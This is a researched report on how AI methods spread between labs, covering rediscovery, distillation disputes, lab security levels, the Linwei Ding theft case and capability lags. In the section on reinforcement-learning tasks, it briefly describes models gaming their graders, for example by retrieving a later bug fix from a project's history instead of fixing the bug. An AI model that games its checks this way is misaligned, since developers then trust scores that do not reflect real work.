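RoseTTAFold scored an average of 80.3 percent on the contest's proteins, against 90.2 percent for AlphaFold 2. The score measures how closely a predicted shape matches the real one, so RoseTTAFold was about twice as far from a perfect match as AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI read both numbers off a graph, so the decimal places may not be exact.

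Some of the gap may be due to compute. The academics trained RoseTTAFold for four weeks on 64 chips, which Epoch AI estimates was about half the compute used for AlphaFold 2. Epoch guesses that AlphaFold 2 would still have been more accurate with equal compute, which would mean that the details DeepMind had not yet published contributed to its accuracy. RoseTTAFold was a great advance on earlier tools for a biologist who needed a usable prediction in July 2021, but a ten-point deficit would have been a serious problem for a company trying to sell the most accurate system.

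### Finding the same thing separately

Labs can also reach the same result without a demonstration because they are working on the same problem. The Chinchilla scaling laws may be an example. DeepMind published them in March 2022 as a rule for dividing training compute between a larger model and more text. Developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla, with a quarter as many weights and more than four times as much text, used roughly the same compute and performed better.

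Buck and Anders write that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew these laws before DeepMind published them. They don't say how they know this, and theirs is a single account. OpenAI probably had not found the laws by 2020, when it trained GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens per weight, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. If Buck and Anders are right, all three labs probably learned the laws within a period of less than two years.

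The three labs may not have made the discovery independently. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and could have brought the idea, or the beginnings of it, with them. DeepMind, however, seems to have reached the result through its own experiments, in which it trained more than 400 models.

If the account is right, DeepMind's two closest competitors learned very little from its paper. Labs that had not been able to run such experiments themselves gained the most. DeepMind could have kept the rule from those labs for a while by not publishing, but it would have gained no advantage over OpenAI.

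### Telling a leak from a rediscovery

When two labs use the same method, the most useful evidence of whether the second copied the first is usually a record of the second lab's earlier work. If its logs show early versions of the method from before the first lab's announcement, or before a particular engineer moved from the first lab to the second, it probably developed the method independently. Outsiders rarely see such logs, but papers sometimes serve the same purpose. DeepSeek's paper on GRPO shows that the company was using reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning months before o1 appeared.

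A team's failed attempts can also help show whether it discovered a method or was told about it. A team that discovers a method normally tries several versions that don't work, while a team that has been told the answer can skip most of them. A long list of failures therefore strongly suggests that the team didn't already know the answer, but a short list doesn't prove that anyone leaked it, since researchers are sometimes lucky.

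Agreement on arbitrary details is another clue that a method leaked. Two teams solving the same problem should often settle on the same design if it is clearly the best, but they have no reason to choose the same arbitrary setting. Moonshot's QK-Clip, for instance, takes effect when an attention score exceeds 100, a round number that anybody might choose. If two labs had each kept such a method secret and both had set the limit at 137, a leak would be the more likely explanation.

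Researchers can also test whether a leak was necessary by trying to get the same result from public information. In January 2025, media outlets reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models, though the web pages used to train its base model included some answers from OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, told *Nature* that he couldn't be completely sure, but that other labs' attempts to replicate R1 suggested DeepSeek's recipe was good enough without copying. The replications show that DeepSeek could have built R1 this way, but they don't rule out copying.

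Similar results at the same time are poor evidence of a leak. *You could have trained the Kimi K1.5*, by morluto, points out that DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 came out on the same day. Their developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, had both dispensed with process reward models. But both had seen o1 four months earlier and could read the same research. Two good teams with the same hint and similar tools might well finish at the same time without ever speaking to each other.

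Many real cases probably combine a lab's own work with a hint from outside. Suppose a researcher at a lab working on process reward models in October 2024 hears from a friend that checking the final answer is enough. The lab still has to write the software, collect the questions and train the model, so its logs will contain months of genuine work. The remark may have saved it several more months, but the only sign of this in the logs would be that the lab gave up on process reward models rather early.

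## Learning from a rival's model outputs

A lab that can't hire a rival's researchers can still use distillation, which means buying answers from the rival's model and training its own model on them. This can close much of a capability gap without giving the lab any more of the rival's know-how.

### Two meanings of distillation

Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, traces distillation to Google researchers who developed it in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. In the original version, the student learns to match the probability the teacher gives to each possible answer.

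Suppose a language model has to continue the sentence "The cat slept on the". The teacher gives "sofa" a probability of 60 percent, "bed" 30 percent and "roof" 10 percent. The student gives them 40, 20 and 40 percent. The training software measures the mismatch with this formula, in which *p* is the teacher's probability for a word and *q* is the student's:

loss = −Σ *p* × ln *q*

The loss here is 1.12, and the software adjusts the student's weights to reduce it. The lowest possible loss is 0.90, when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. From one example, the student learns that "sofa" is the best choice, "bed" is a reasonable alternative and "roof" is unlikely.

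People now also use "distillation" more loosely, to mean training a student on text that the teacher has written. Epoch AI considers this usage inaccurate, but it is what most people mean when they argue about Chinese labs. If the teacher writes "sofa", the student learns only that the teacher chose "sofa" this time, and it would need many more samples to learn how likely the teacher was to write "bed" or "roof". The advantage is that the follower needs only the text. Companies that sell access to closed models usually show customers at most a few of these probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of them, so the original form of distillation still works with those models.

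Neither version gives the follower the teacher's architecture, optimizer or training software, or the experiments behind them. Toner told the Senate that a developer can't steal a whole model through distillation, but can use it to speed up or skip some stages of building its own. Distillation is mainly used to produce training data. A follower can also use a stronger model to write practice problems or grade another model's work. That comes closer to transferring know-how, because good problems and reliable grading are a large part of a post-training recipe, but the follower still has to know how to train a model with them.

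Labs also distil their own models. Google, for example, makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models.

### What R1's students learned

DeepSeek ran the most informative public experiment. It used its reasoning model R1 to generate about 800,000 examples, then trained six smaller open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta to imitate them. This training took two or three passes through the examples and used no reinforcement learning. The table gives percentage scores from the paper *DeepSeek-R1* for five of the six models and, for comparison, two models that were not trained on R1's outputs. The tests are the AIME 2024 mathematics exam, a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH-500) and the science questions in GPQA Diamond.

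| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama 70B, trained on R1's examples | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| Qwen 32B, trained on R1's examples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 14B, trained on R1's examples | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 7B, trained on R1's examples | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B, trained on R1's examples | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
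| Qwen 32B, trained with reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

Two versions of Qwen 32B show that a company can get a capable reasoning model without knowing how to develop that capability itself. DeepSeek trained one version with its own reinforcement learning method for more than 10,000 steps, and it solved 47 percent of the AIME problems. The other was trained only to imitate R1's examples and solved 72.6 percent. On this evidence, a company that had access to a strong teacher model but didn't know how to train a reasoning model would have done better than one that knew DeepSeek's method but had no teacher.

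The student was also cheap to train, but only because other companies had already paid for most of the work. Alibaba had pretrained Qwen, and DeepSeek had trained R1. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of examples, at about 5,000 tokens each. DeepSeek pretrained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 3,000 times as many.

### Why the gain depends on the test

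The smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 9 points higher than GPT-4o on MATH-500 but 16 points lower on GPQA Diamond. The science questions in GPQA Diamond have four answer options each, so the student's score of 33.8 is not far above the 25 expected from guessing.

The most likely reason is that the two tests require different things. A student can solve many school mathematics problems if it learns to work in steps, check its results and go back when something is wrong, and R1's examples show this repeatedly. The science questions also require many facts. A small model has less room to store them, and 800,000 examples can't cover all of physics, chemistry and biology. The larger students' results fit this explanation, as Llama 70B did slightly worse than Qwen 32B on AIME but 3 points better on the science questions.

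The choice of student models also favoured mathematics. The two smallest started from versions of Qwen that Alibaba had specialised in the subject, so they already had much of the ability they needed. MATH-500 is also too easy to separate good models. Qwen 7B came within 5 points of R1 on it but trailed by 24 on AIME.

Epoch AI estimated from these results that distillation cuts the pretraining compute needed by a factor of several for the science questions and by a factor of hundreds or more for mathematics. A lab that wants a model for one narrow skill can therefore save far more compute than a lab that wants a good general model.

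### How much compute distillation saves overall

Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that distillation can probably reduce the compute needed for broad capability several-fold, but not tenfold. If a lab has a tenth of the leader's compute and distillation makes it three times as efficient, it still has less than a third of the leader's effective compute. But unlike a published method, distillation benefits the follower almost exclusively, because the leader has no better model to learn from.

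The evidence for "several-fold" is thin, as Epoch AI admits. One example is Olmo 3, a fully open model that outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so distillation contributed at most a factor of six. The other example is OpenAI's "mini" models, which, judging by their speed, may have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, but the mini models do much worse on some tests, especially those that require recalling facts.

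Using fewer tokens and using fewer weights are different savings, and neither translates directly into a compute saving. A developer might also distil mainly the skills that popular benchmarks measure, and the student model's scores would then overstate its other abilities.

### Why followers still need reinforcement learning

A model trained only to imitate another is unlikely to surpass it. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that further advances may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. They expected that reinforcement learning would also substantially improve their distilled models, but left that for others to try.

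Imitation also prepares a model poorly for long tasks. Suppose a student model learns to fix software from records of a teacher model that rarely makes mistakes. The student will make more mistakes than the teacher and end up in situations that the records never show. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task itself, so it gets practice at recovering from its own errors. Epoch AI, citing the researcher Nathan Lambert, thinks models typically need large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well in many settings, so followers will have to build the practice environments and run the training themselves.

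A follower that never learns to do this has to go back to the rival's model for every new skill. In November 2024 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained an Alibaba model on answers from OpenAI's o1 and warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

### Anthropic's accusation

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the three labs made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, violating its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China.

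| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it was after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading for reinforcement learning, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |

Anthropic attributed the accounts to the three companies with "high confidence", using technical records and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders can't check those records. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because it competes with these companies and supports limits on selling advanced chips to China. It argued that the companies' progress depended "in significant part" on American models and so did not show that the limits had failed.

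The number of exchanges gives a sense of scale, though it doesn't show how much a model improved. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than 1 percent of the total, and less than a fifth of the number of examples DeepSeek generated from R1 to train its own student models. If Anthropic found most of DeepSeek's exchanges, Claude's answers probably made up only a small part of DeepSeek's training data. MiniMax, by contrast, could have collected 100 billion tokens, according to an estimate by Epoch AI. That is 25 times as many as it takes to distil R1, and Epoch AI agrees with Lambert that it could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

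Anthropic caught MiniMax training on Claude's outputs before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during that period, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If this account is right, MiniMax was relying on Claude for skills it could not yet teach its own model as well by itself.

### The American government's case and the reply

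In April 2026 the White House made a similar accusation in a memo by its science adviser, Michael Kratsios. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as labs get better at detecting distillation. Better detection could prevent a follower from learning from a leading lab's next model, but it can't remove what the follower's model has already learned.

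In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government probably knew. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy.

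The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3, saying it leaves out the true cost of data obtained through distillation (Help Net Security, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, 2026). They believe DeepSeek used American models to help train both V3 and R1. DeepSeek has denied training R1 on OpenAI's reasoning or deliberately putting OpenAI's answers into V3's pretraining data. Both accounts could be true if DeepSeek used American models' outputs at a stage its statements don't cover, such as V3's post-training.

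DeepSeek's own experiments are some evidence that it didn't need o1's reasoning. Its researchers applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose to 22.3 percent, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own post-trained version. That is far below R1's 79.8 percent, but the model can't have learned to reason from o1.

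China's embassy in Washington rejected the White House's claim as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026, describes a private meeting in Chengdu in July at which Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no specific commitments.

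The same investigation drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. In government documents, Chinese officials encourage companies to distil models so that factories can run AI cheaply, but don't tell them to distil American models.

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, sees strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but thinks this is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up and says that public information doesn't show how much it helps.

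The two insiders' view fits what Chinese labs have published. Nobody could have learned multi-head latent attention, the repairs to Muon or DeepSeek's sparse attention by reading Claude's answers, and these methods made large models much cheaper to train or run. Distillation could have contributed more to coding and agentic work, the skills that Anthropic says MiniMax and Moonshot sought. No public study has compared versions of one of these models trained with and without American models' outputs, which would be necessary to settle the argument.

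American labs have not sued over distillation. In Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), a Chinese specialist in intellectual property says they lobby instead because neither country's law gives them a clear basis for a claim. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service, so a company that ignores the terms breaks a contract. Toner suggests that distillation might also count as improperly acquiring a trade secret if it recreated a competitor's training data, but a lab would have to explain how text it sends to its customers is a secret.

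### Hiding the reasoning

The most direct defence is to hide a reasoning model's working, as OpenAI did with o1. The working makes the model's outputs so valuable as training examples. On mathematics competition problems from 2024, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem. A follower that sees only the final answer, such as 12, has just that number to imitate and must find some other way to learn how to reach it.

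A rival that sees only a model's final answer could use it as an answer key for its own reinforcement learning, but it needs to know how to do reinforcement learning. Hiding the reasoning therefore turns an easy way to gain capability into one that requires more know-how.

Hiding a model's raw reasoning is far from a complete defence. The Shanghai team needed only about 5,000 of o1's answers, without the raw reasoning, to build a set of 10,750 training examples in two languages. Anthropic says that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's hidden reasoning from what it could see. A reconstruction may differ from the original but could still be good enough to train on.

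Hiding a model's reasoning also hurts honest users. A programmer whose agent has broken something can't read its reasoning to find the mistake, and a scientist has to trust a summary. A competitor that shows the full reasoning, as DeepSeek does with R1, can offer these users something that OpenAI doesn't.

### Restricting access

Labs also look for accounts whose activity looks more like data collection than ordinary customer use. Anthropic has built software to detect such activity, shares information with other labs and cloud companies, and has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups. The American agencies recommend that labs also give suspected distillers shallower reasoning or a weaker model without telling them.

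Mistakes are hard to avoid because distillers are rare. Suppose that 100 of a lab's 100,000 accounts are distilling, and that its software catches 95 of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 999 innocent customers, more than ten for every distiller it caught. The lab loses those customers' business if it blocks them, and if it secretly gives them worse answers, they may conclude that the model isn't very good. Toner warned senators that strict measures could make American companies less competitive, and said that many academics distil commercial models for legitimate research.

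The surest way to prevent distillation is not to sell the model. Epoch AI notes that leading labs could keep their most powerful models for themselves or for selected customers. Rivals would then have no model to copy and no demonstration of what is possible. But the lab would lose revenue that pays for its chips, while its competitors kept selling. It could instead release only a smaller model distilled from its best one, so that rivals could learn only from the copy. That works as long as no competitor offers customers something better.

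## How labs guard their methods, and at what cost

A lab that sells answers from its model can still try to hide how it made the model. Secrets short enough to repeat in conversation are much harder to keep than those that fill thousands of files. A lab can protect itself by limiting what each employee knows, but this slows its research.

### Secrets worth $100 million

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was sure that people were trying to steal them and thought "they may be succeeding", according to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

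Amodei didn't explain the figure, but it is plausible. A method that cuts compute by 10 percent saves $100 million on a $1 billion training run. Muon would save that much even by the lowest published estimate of its benefits, and its central idea can be stated in one sentence.

But one secret of this size would not put a lab far ahead. Amodei said at the same event that the cost of producing a given level of intelligence falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 10 percent saving equals about four weeks of progress, and a lab would need about 13 such secrets to be a year ahead.

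The argument that know-how stays proprietary is more convincing if a lab has many secrets. Suppose a leading lab has 13 unpublished methods that each cut costs by 10 percent. If the savings multiply, the lab cuts its costs by 75 percent, while a rival that learns three of the methods saves only 27 percent. Outsiders who hear about those three might conclude that know-how spreads quickly, although the leader has kept most of its advantage. In practice, some of the savings would overlap, and the rival would probably discover some of the other ten methods itself.

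Soon after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that in some weeks Anthropic makes its models about 20 percent more efficient to run. If improvements come that often, a rival would struggle to keep up, and any method it stole would soon be out of date.

Amodei has a reason to stress the danger of theft. At CFR he immediately went on to ask the American government for more help defending companies like his, and he gave no example of a stolen method. But he didn't blame theft for DeepSeek's success, which would have been an obvious way to support his request. He called DeepSeek the first Chinese company to produce the same kind of engineering innovations as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

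### Aschenbrenner's case for a lockdown

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a more alarming version of the argument in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He believed that American labs were discovering the key methods for building AI as capable as people but protecting them no better than an ordinary start-up would. He wrote that too many employees knew the methods and that some talked about them at parties. He thought leaked methods were the most likely way for China to stay competitive, and he expected the most important ones to reach China within one to two years unless labs drastically tightened their security.

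Those two years ended in June 2026. Chinese labs have stayed close to the frontier, as Aschenbrenner feared, but they may not have needed to steal anything. DeepSeek had published GRPO, its reinforcement learning method, four months before his essay came out, and Chinese labs could later learn from OpenAI's o1 and train on American models' answers. No public evidence links any of their main methods to theft. But a stolen training trick might leave no mark on the finished model, so his forecast could have come true without anyone outside the labs involved knowing.

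He also argued that secrecy was practical, because trading firms manage to protect strategies that an employee could explain to a competitor in an hour. But many trading firms pay departing staff to stay out of the industry for months under non-compete agreements, which California voids.

### What is easiest to protect

Labs can best protect know-how that is too extensive to memorise and leaves little trace in the product, such as a large training system. Someone who stole a model would get its abilities but not the system that produced it. Amodei told ChinaTalk that running a stolen model is not that difficult, but using it to develop the next model is substantially harder, because the original developer optimised it for a different cluster of chips.

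Outsiders also learn little about how a lab prepares its data. A departing engineer might remember a rule for discarding bad web pages, but probably not the hundreds of smaller decisions about what to keep, how often to repeat it and when to use it in training. The engineer's new employer would have to make many of those decisions again for its own text.

Records of failed experiments may be even safer. They never appear in a product and rarely in a paper, and most researchers remember only the failures they were involved in. Suppose a lab has run 2,000 small experiments and a researcher remembers 50 of them. If the researcher leaves, the new employer can avoid repeating those 50, but the old lab still has the full record.

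A one-line change to an optimizer has none of these protections, however valuable it is, so the kind of secret Amodei described is the hardest for labs to protect.

### Tasks for reinforcement learning

Labs also guard the tasks they use for reinforcement learning. Each task includes instructions and a grader, usually a program or another model, that scores each attempt. The model works in an environment, such as a copy of a software project with a bug to fix, or an imitation holiday rental website where it must find the cheapest two-bedroom flat for certain dates.

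For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain asked about this market in interviews with 18 people who worked at start-ups that sell environments, frontier labs, or newer, smaller labs. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though a few complex programming tasks cost $20,000. SemiAnalysis later put the price of a decent coding task at more than $5,000, so prices may have risen or labs may now want harder tasks. An imitation of a complicated product such as Slack can cost about $300,000.

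Two founders of environment start-ups independently said that a lab pays four to five times as much for exclusive rights. At $1,000 each, 10,000 tasks would cost $10 million without exclusive rights and $40 million to $50 million with them. The lab would be paying at least an extra $30 million to stop competitors from buying the same tasks. Such deals are better evidence that labs value secrecy than an executive's speech is.

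Even under an exclusive deal, the supplier's staff know what kind of task the lab wanted, and unless the contract forbids it, they can make similar ones for someone else. One founder said that labs had recently begun building many more environments themselves. Barber and Denain list keeping training priorities confidential as one reason. Labs also want to avoid paying a supplier's profit margin, and they know more than most suppliers about some subjects, such as AI research.

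Making good tasks takes a lot of know-how. Models find ways to get a high score without doing the work. For example, a model that has to fix a bug may search the project's history for a later version that contains the fix. Developers usually need many attempts to close such loopholes. The tasks also can't be too hard or too easy. Several people told Barber and Denain that a model should succeed in at least 2 or 3 percent of its attempts, and one suggested discarding a task once the model succeeds about 70 percent of the time.

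A rival could learn these rules of thumb in a conversation and still lack a large supply of tasks that satisfy them. Founders said the main difficulty was keeping quality high while producing more tasks, which means managing many experts and checking their work. They sell this service and may exaggerate how hard it is, but a researcher at one of the smaller labs also complained about it. Stolen tasks would save a rival some of this work, but only until its model had learned to solve most of them.

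### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights is the most detailed study of how a lab could protect its methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. They identified 44 ways of obtaining a lab's methods, in nine categories that include hacking, stolen passwords, spying on people, physical break-ins and compromised suppliers. Thirty-eight came from an earlier RAND report about protecting model weights. The team added the other six mainly because people can talk about a method or see it on a screen.

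The experts were most worried about spying that relies on people, and about employees who say too much at a conference or a party. They thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and careless handling of departing staff, because these depend on the lab's mistakes rather than the thief's skill. Security staff at frontier labs also mentioned the newer risk that an internal AI assistant with access to all the company's code could reveal one team's secret project to another.

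Brass-Gershovich and colleagues then described five levels of security. Each adds to the one below and should stop a more capable opponent.

| Level | Opponent | Opponent's resources for one operation | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Software that detects intruders |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; formal exit procedures |
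| 3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Formal lists of who may see each project; no personal devices for research; monitoring of staff behaviour |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Research networks cut off from the internet; soundproof rooms; strict rules on foreign travel and remote work |
| 5 | The most capable states, on their highest priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Isolated buildings; government-style vetting; no remote work on the methods |

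A disloyal employee has far less money than a criminal group but starts with access to the lab's systems, so the two require a similar level of defence. Even at level 5, according to the report, a lab could plausibly claim only to stop most of the highest-priority operations. A lab that thinks thieves are more likely to go after its weights than its methods can, for example, protect the weights at level 4 and the methods at level 2.

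The experts largely agreed on the first two levels, the danger from insiders, and the need to divide up knowledge. They disagreed about physical protection. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and electronic shielding were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential against a hostile state. The experts also disagreed about whether the methods were valuable enough to justify the stricter measures in general, though hardly anyone denied that these would improve security or that they would be expensive and disruptive.

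These are judgements about what a thief could do rather than counts of actual thefts. Of the 20 experts, eight listed security engineering or security leadership as an area of expertise, and only one listed AI research. The group was therefore better qualified to judge how a method might leak than how much the precautions would slow researchers down.

### Compartmentalization and what it costs

The report's central recommendation is compartmentalization, or splitting knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At level 2, people informally limit what they share to those who need to know. At level 3, each project has its own access list and confidentiality agreement, and possibly a code name. At level 4, encryption separates the projects, and at level 5, nobody may work on more than one of the most sensitive projects.

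Compartments limit the damage when someone leaves or turns out to be a spy. In the example of the lab with 13 secret methods, an employee who knows all of them could give a rival the full 75 percent saving, while one who knows three could give it a 27 percent saving.

But researchers often make progress by comparing notes. In a lab of 200 researchers who can all talk freely, 19,900 pairs might notice that they are working on related problems. If the lab divides them into ten closed teams of 20, only 1,900 pairs remain. Most of the lost conversations would have been useless, but the lab can't tell in advance which ones.

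Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that the level 5 rule would be particularly hard on AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas. Zhipu AI, for example, might have dropped multi-head latent attention if its attention researchers had not been allowed to know the details of the Muon optimizer.

The higher levels would also change employees' daily lives. At level 4 the lab restricts foreign travel, reviews what staff publish and say on social media, requires them to report certain relationships, and allows remote work only from approved places. Level 5 may include living quarters on site. Researchers who dislike these rules can take what they know to a competitor that doesn't have them, so strict security could cause some leaks.

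Whether secrecy helps a lab depends on how much it slows the lab's own research. Suppose a rival copies everything a leader does after six months, and stricter security rules extend the delay to nine. If the leader's research continues at the same pace, its lead grows by half. If the rules slow its research by a third, nine months of work produces only what six months did before, and the lab gains nothing. If the rival makes its own discoveries instead of copying, the rules only slow the leader down. Nobody has published a measurement of how much such rules slow an AI lab.

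Some measures take years to prepare, such as constructing a shielded building, vetting hundreds of researchers or checking where all of a lab's hardware came from. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise labs that may need the higher levels to start planning early, and think levels 4 and 5 might require government help.

### What labs are known to do

Labs say little about their security, partly because the details would help a thief. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers might already have the basic protections, but their work doesn't assess any particular company. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei described Anthropic's security at the time as strong but relatively ordinary for a technology company. Its next level was meant to stop capable thieves who don't work for a state, and the two after that were meant to stop states. Those levels are mainly about preventing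 theft of the model itself.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had begun to restrict sensitive projects to selected staff, a practice known as "tenting". While o1 was in development, employees had to check that a colleague was also cleared for the project before discussing it in a shared office. OpenAI also kept some of its technology on computers with no internet connection and controlled access to some rooms with fingerprint scanners. Despite the early reports of Q*, competitors seem to have learned little about o1's method before its release.

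It is hard to tell how often such precautions work. The public hears mostly about methods that labs chose to reveal and thefts that investigators discovered, so it can't work out from these cases how many methods have stayed secret. Even a lab may not know whether someone has copied its methods.

### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, committed the best-documented theft from a leading AI company. He uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded them to his own computer.

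Most of what he took concerned hardware and infrastructure. The files described Google's custom AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and its systems built from graphics processors. They also described a network card that speeds up communication inside Google's supercomputers, and software that lets chips communicate, carry out tasks and work together by the thousands in a training run. Chip designs are not algorithmic know-how, but the software that coordinates the chips is part of a training pipeline. The prosecutors' list includes no model architecture, optimizer, method for filtering data or recipe for reinforcement learning.

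Counts of the material differ. The U.S. Attorney's Office refers to more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), drawing on earlier Reuters coverage, reports about 14,000 pages in total, 105 of which contained trade secrets.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said that while Ding was in China promoting the company, he had an intern use his Google badge to make it look as if Ding was at the office.

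In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, but let the trade-secret convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

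Chhabria was harsher at the sentencing on 1 September, describing "a systematic, brazen effort" to steal Google's property. He gave Ding one day less than 12 months in prison, about twice the top of the standard range of zero to six months, and two years of supervised release (NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage convictions (ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)), and Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

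In October the American government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the start-up investor MiraclePlus and on three related entities. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that Zhisuan had developed software to help train AI models, and that MiraclePlus denies having invested in it. China's commerce ministry said the country's AI progress had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

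The case shows that an insider could copy files from one of the world's richest technology companies for about a year. It is much weaker evidence that stolen methods help rivals build better models. Ding's lawyers argued there was no proof he had sold or profited from the material, and nobody has publicly linked it to a competitive Chinese model.

His lawyers also argued that many Google employees and contractors could see much of what he took. The jury still found that he had stolen trade secrets. But if the lawyers were right, Google could have left him much less to copy by restricting access more tightly.

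## How long rivals take to catch up

Outsiders can't see when a lab learns a rival's method, but they can test the models it releases. In 2026, estimates of how far the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones ranged from less than two months to about ten. The estimates differ partly because researchers use different tests and count the months differently. None directly measures how long know-how takes to spread.

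### How to calculate a capability lag

A researcher takes the follower's score on a test, finds the earliest leading model that scored at least as high, and subtracts the dates:

lag = follower's release date − date when a leading model first reached that score

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, using Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, a common scale for models released at different times. On 4 November 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. The first closed model to score that high was Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released on 1 September, so K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

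On 3 December K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, but its lag had grown to 93 days because 29 more days had passed. The lag grows each day until somebody releases a better open model, and then it drops. The average lag over every day is therefore longer than the average over release days.

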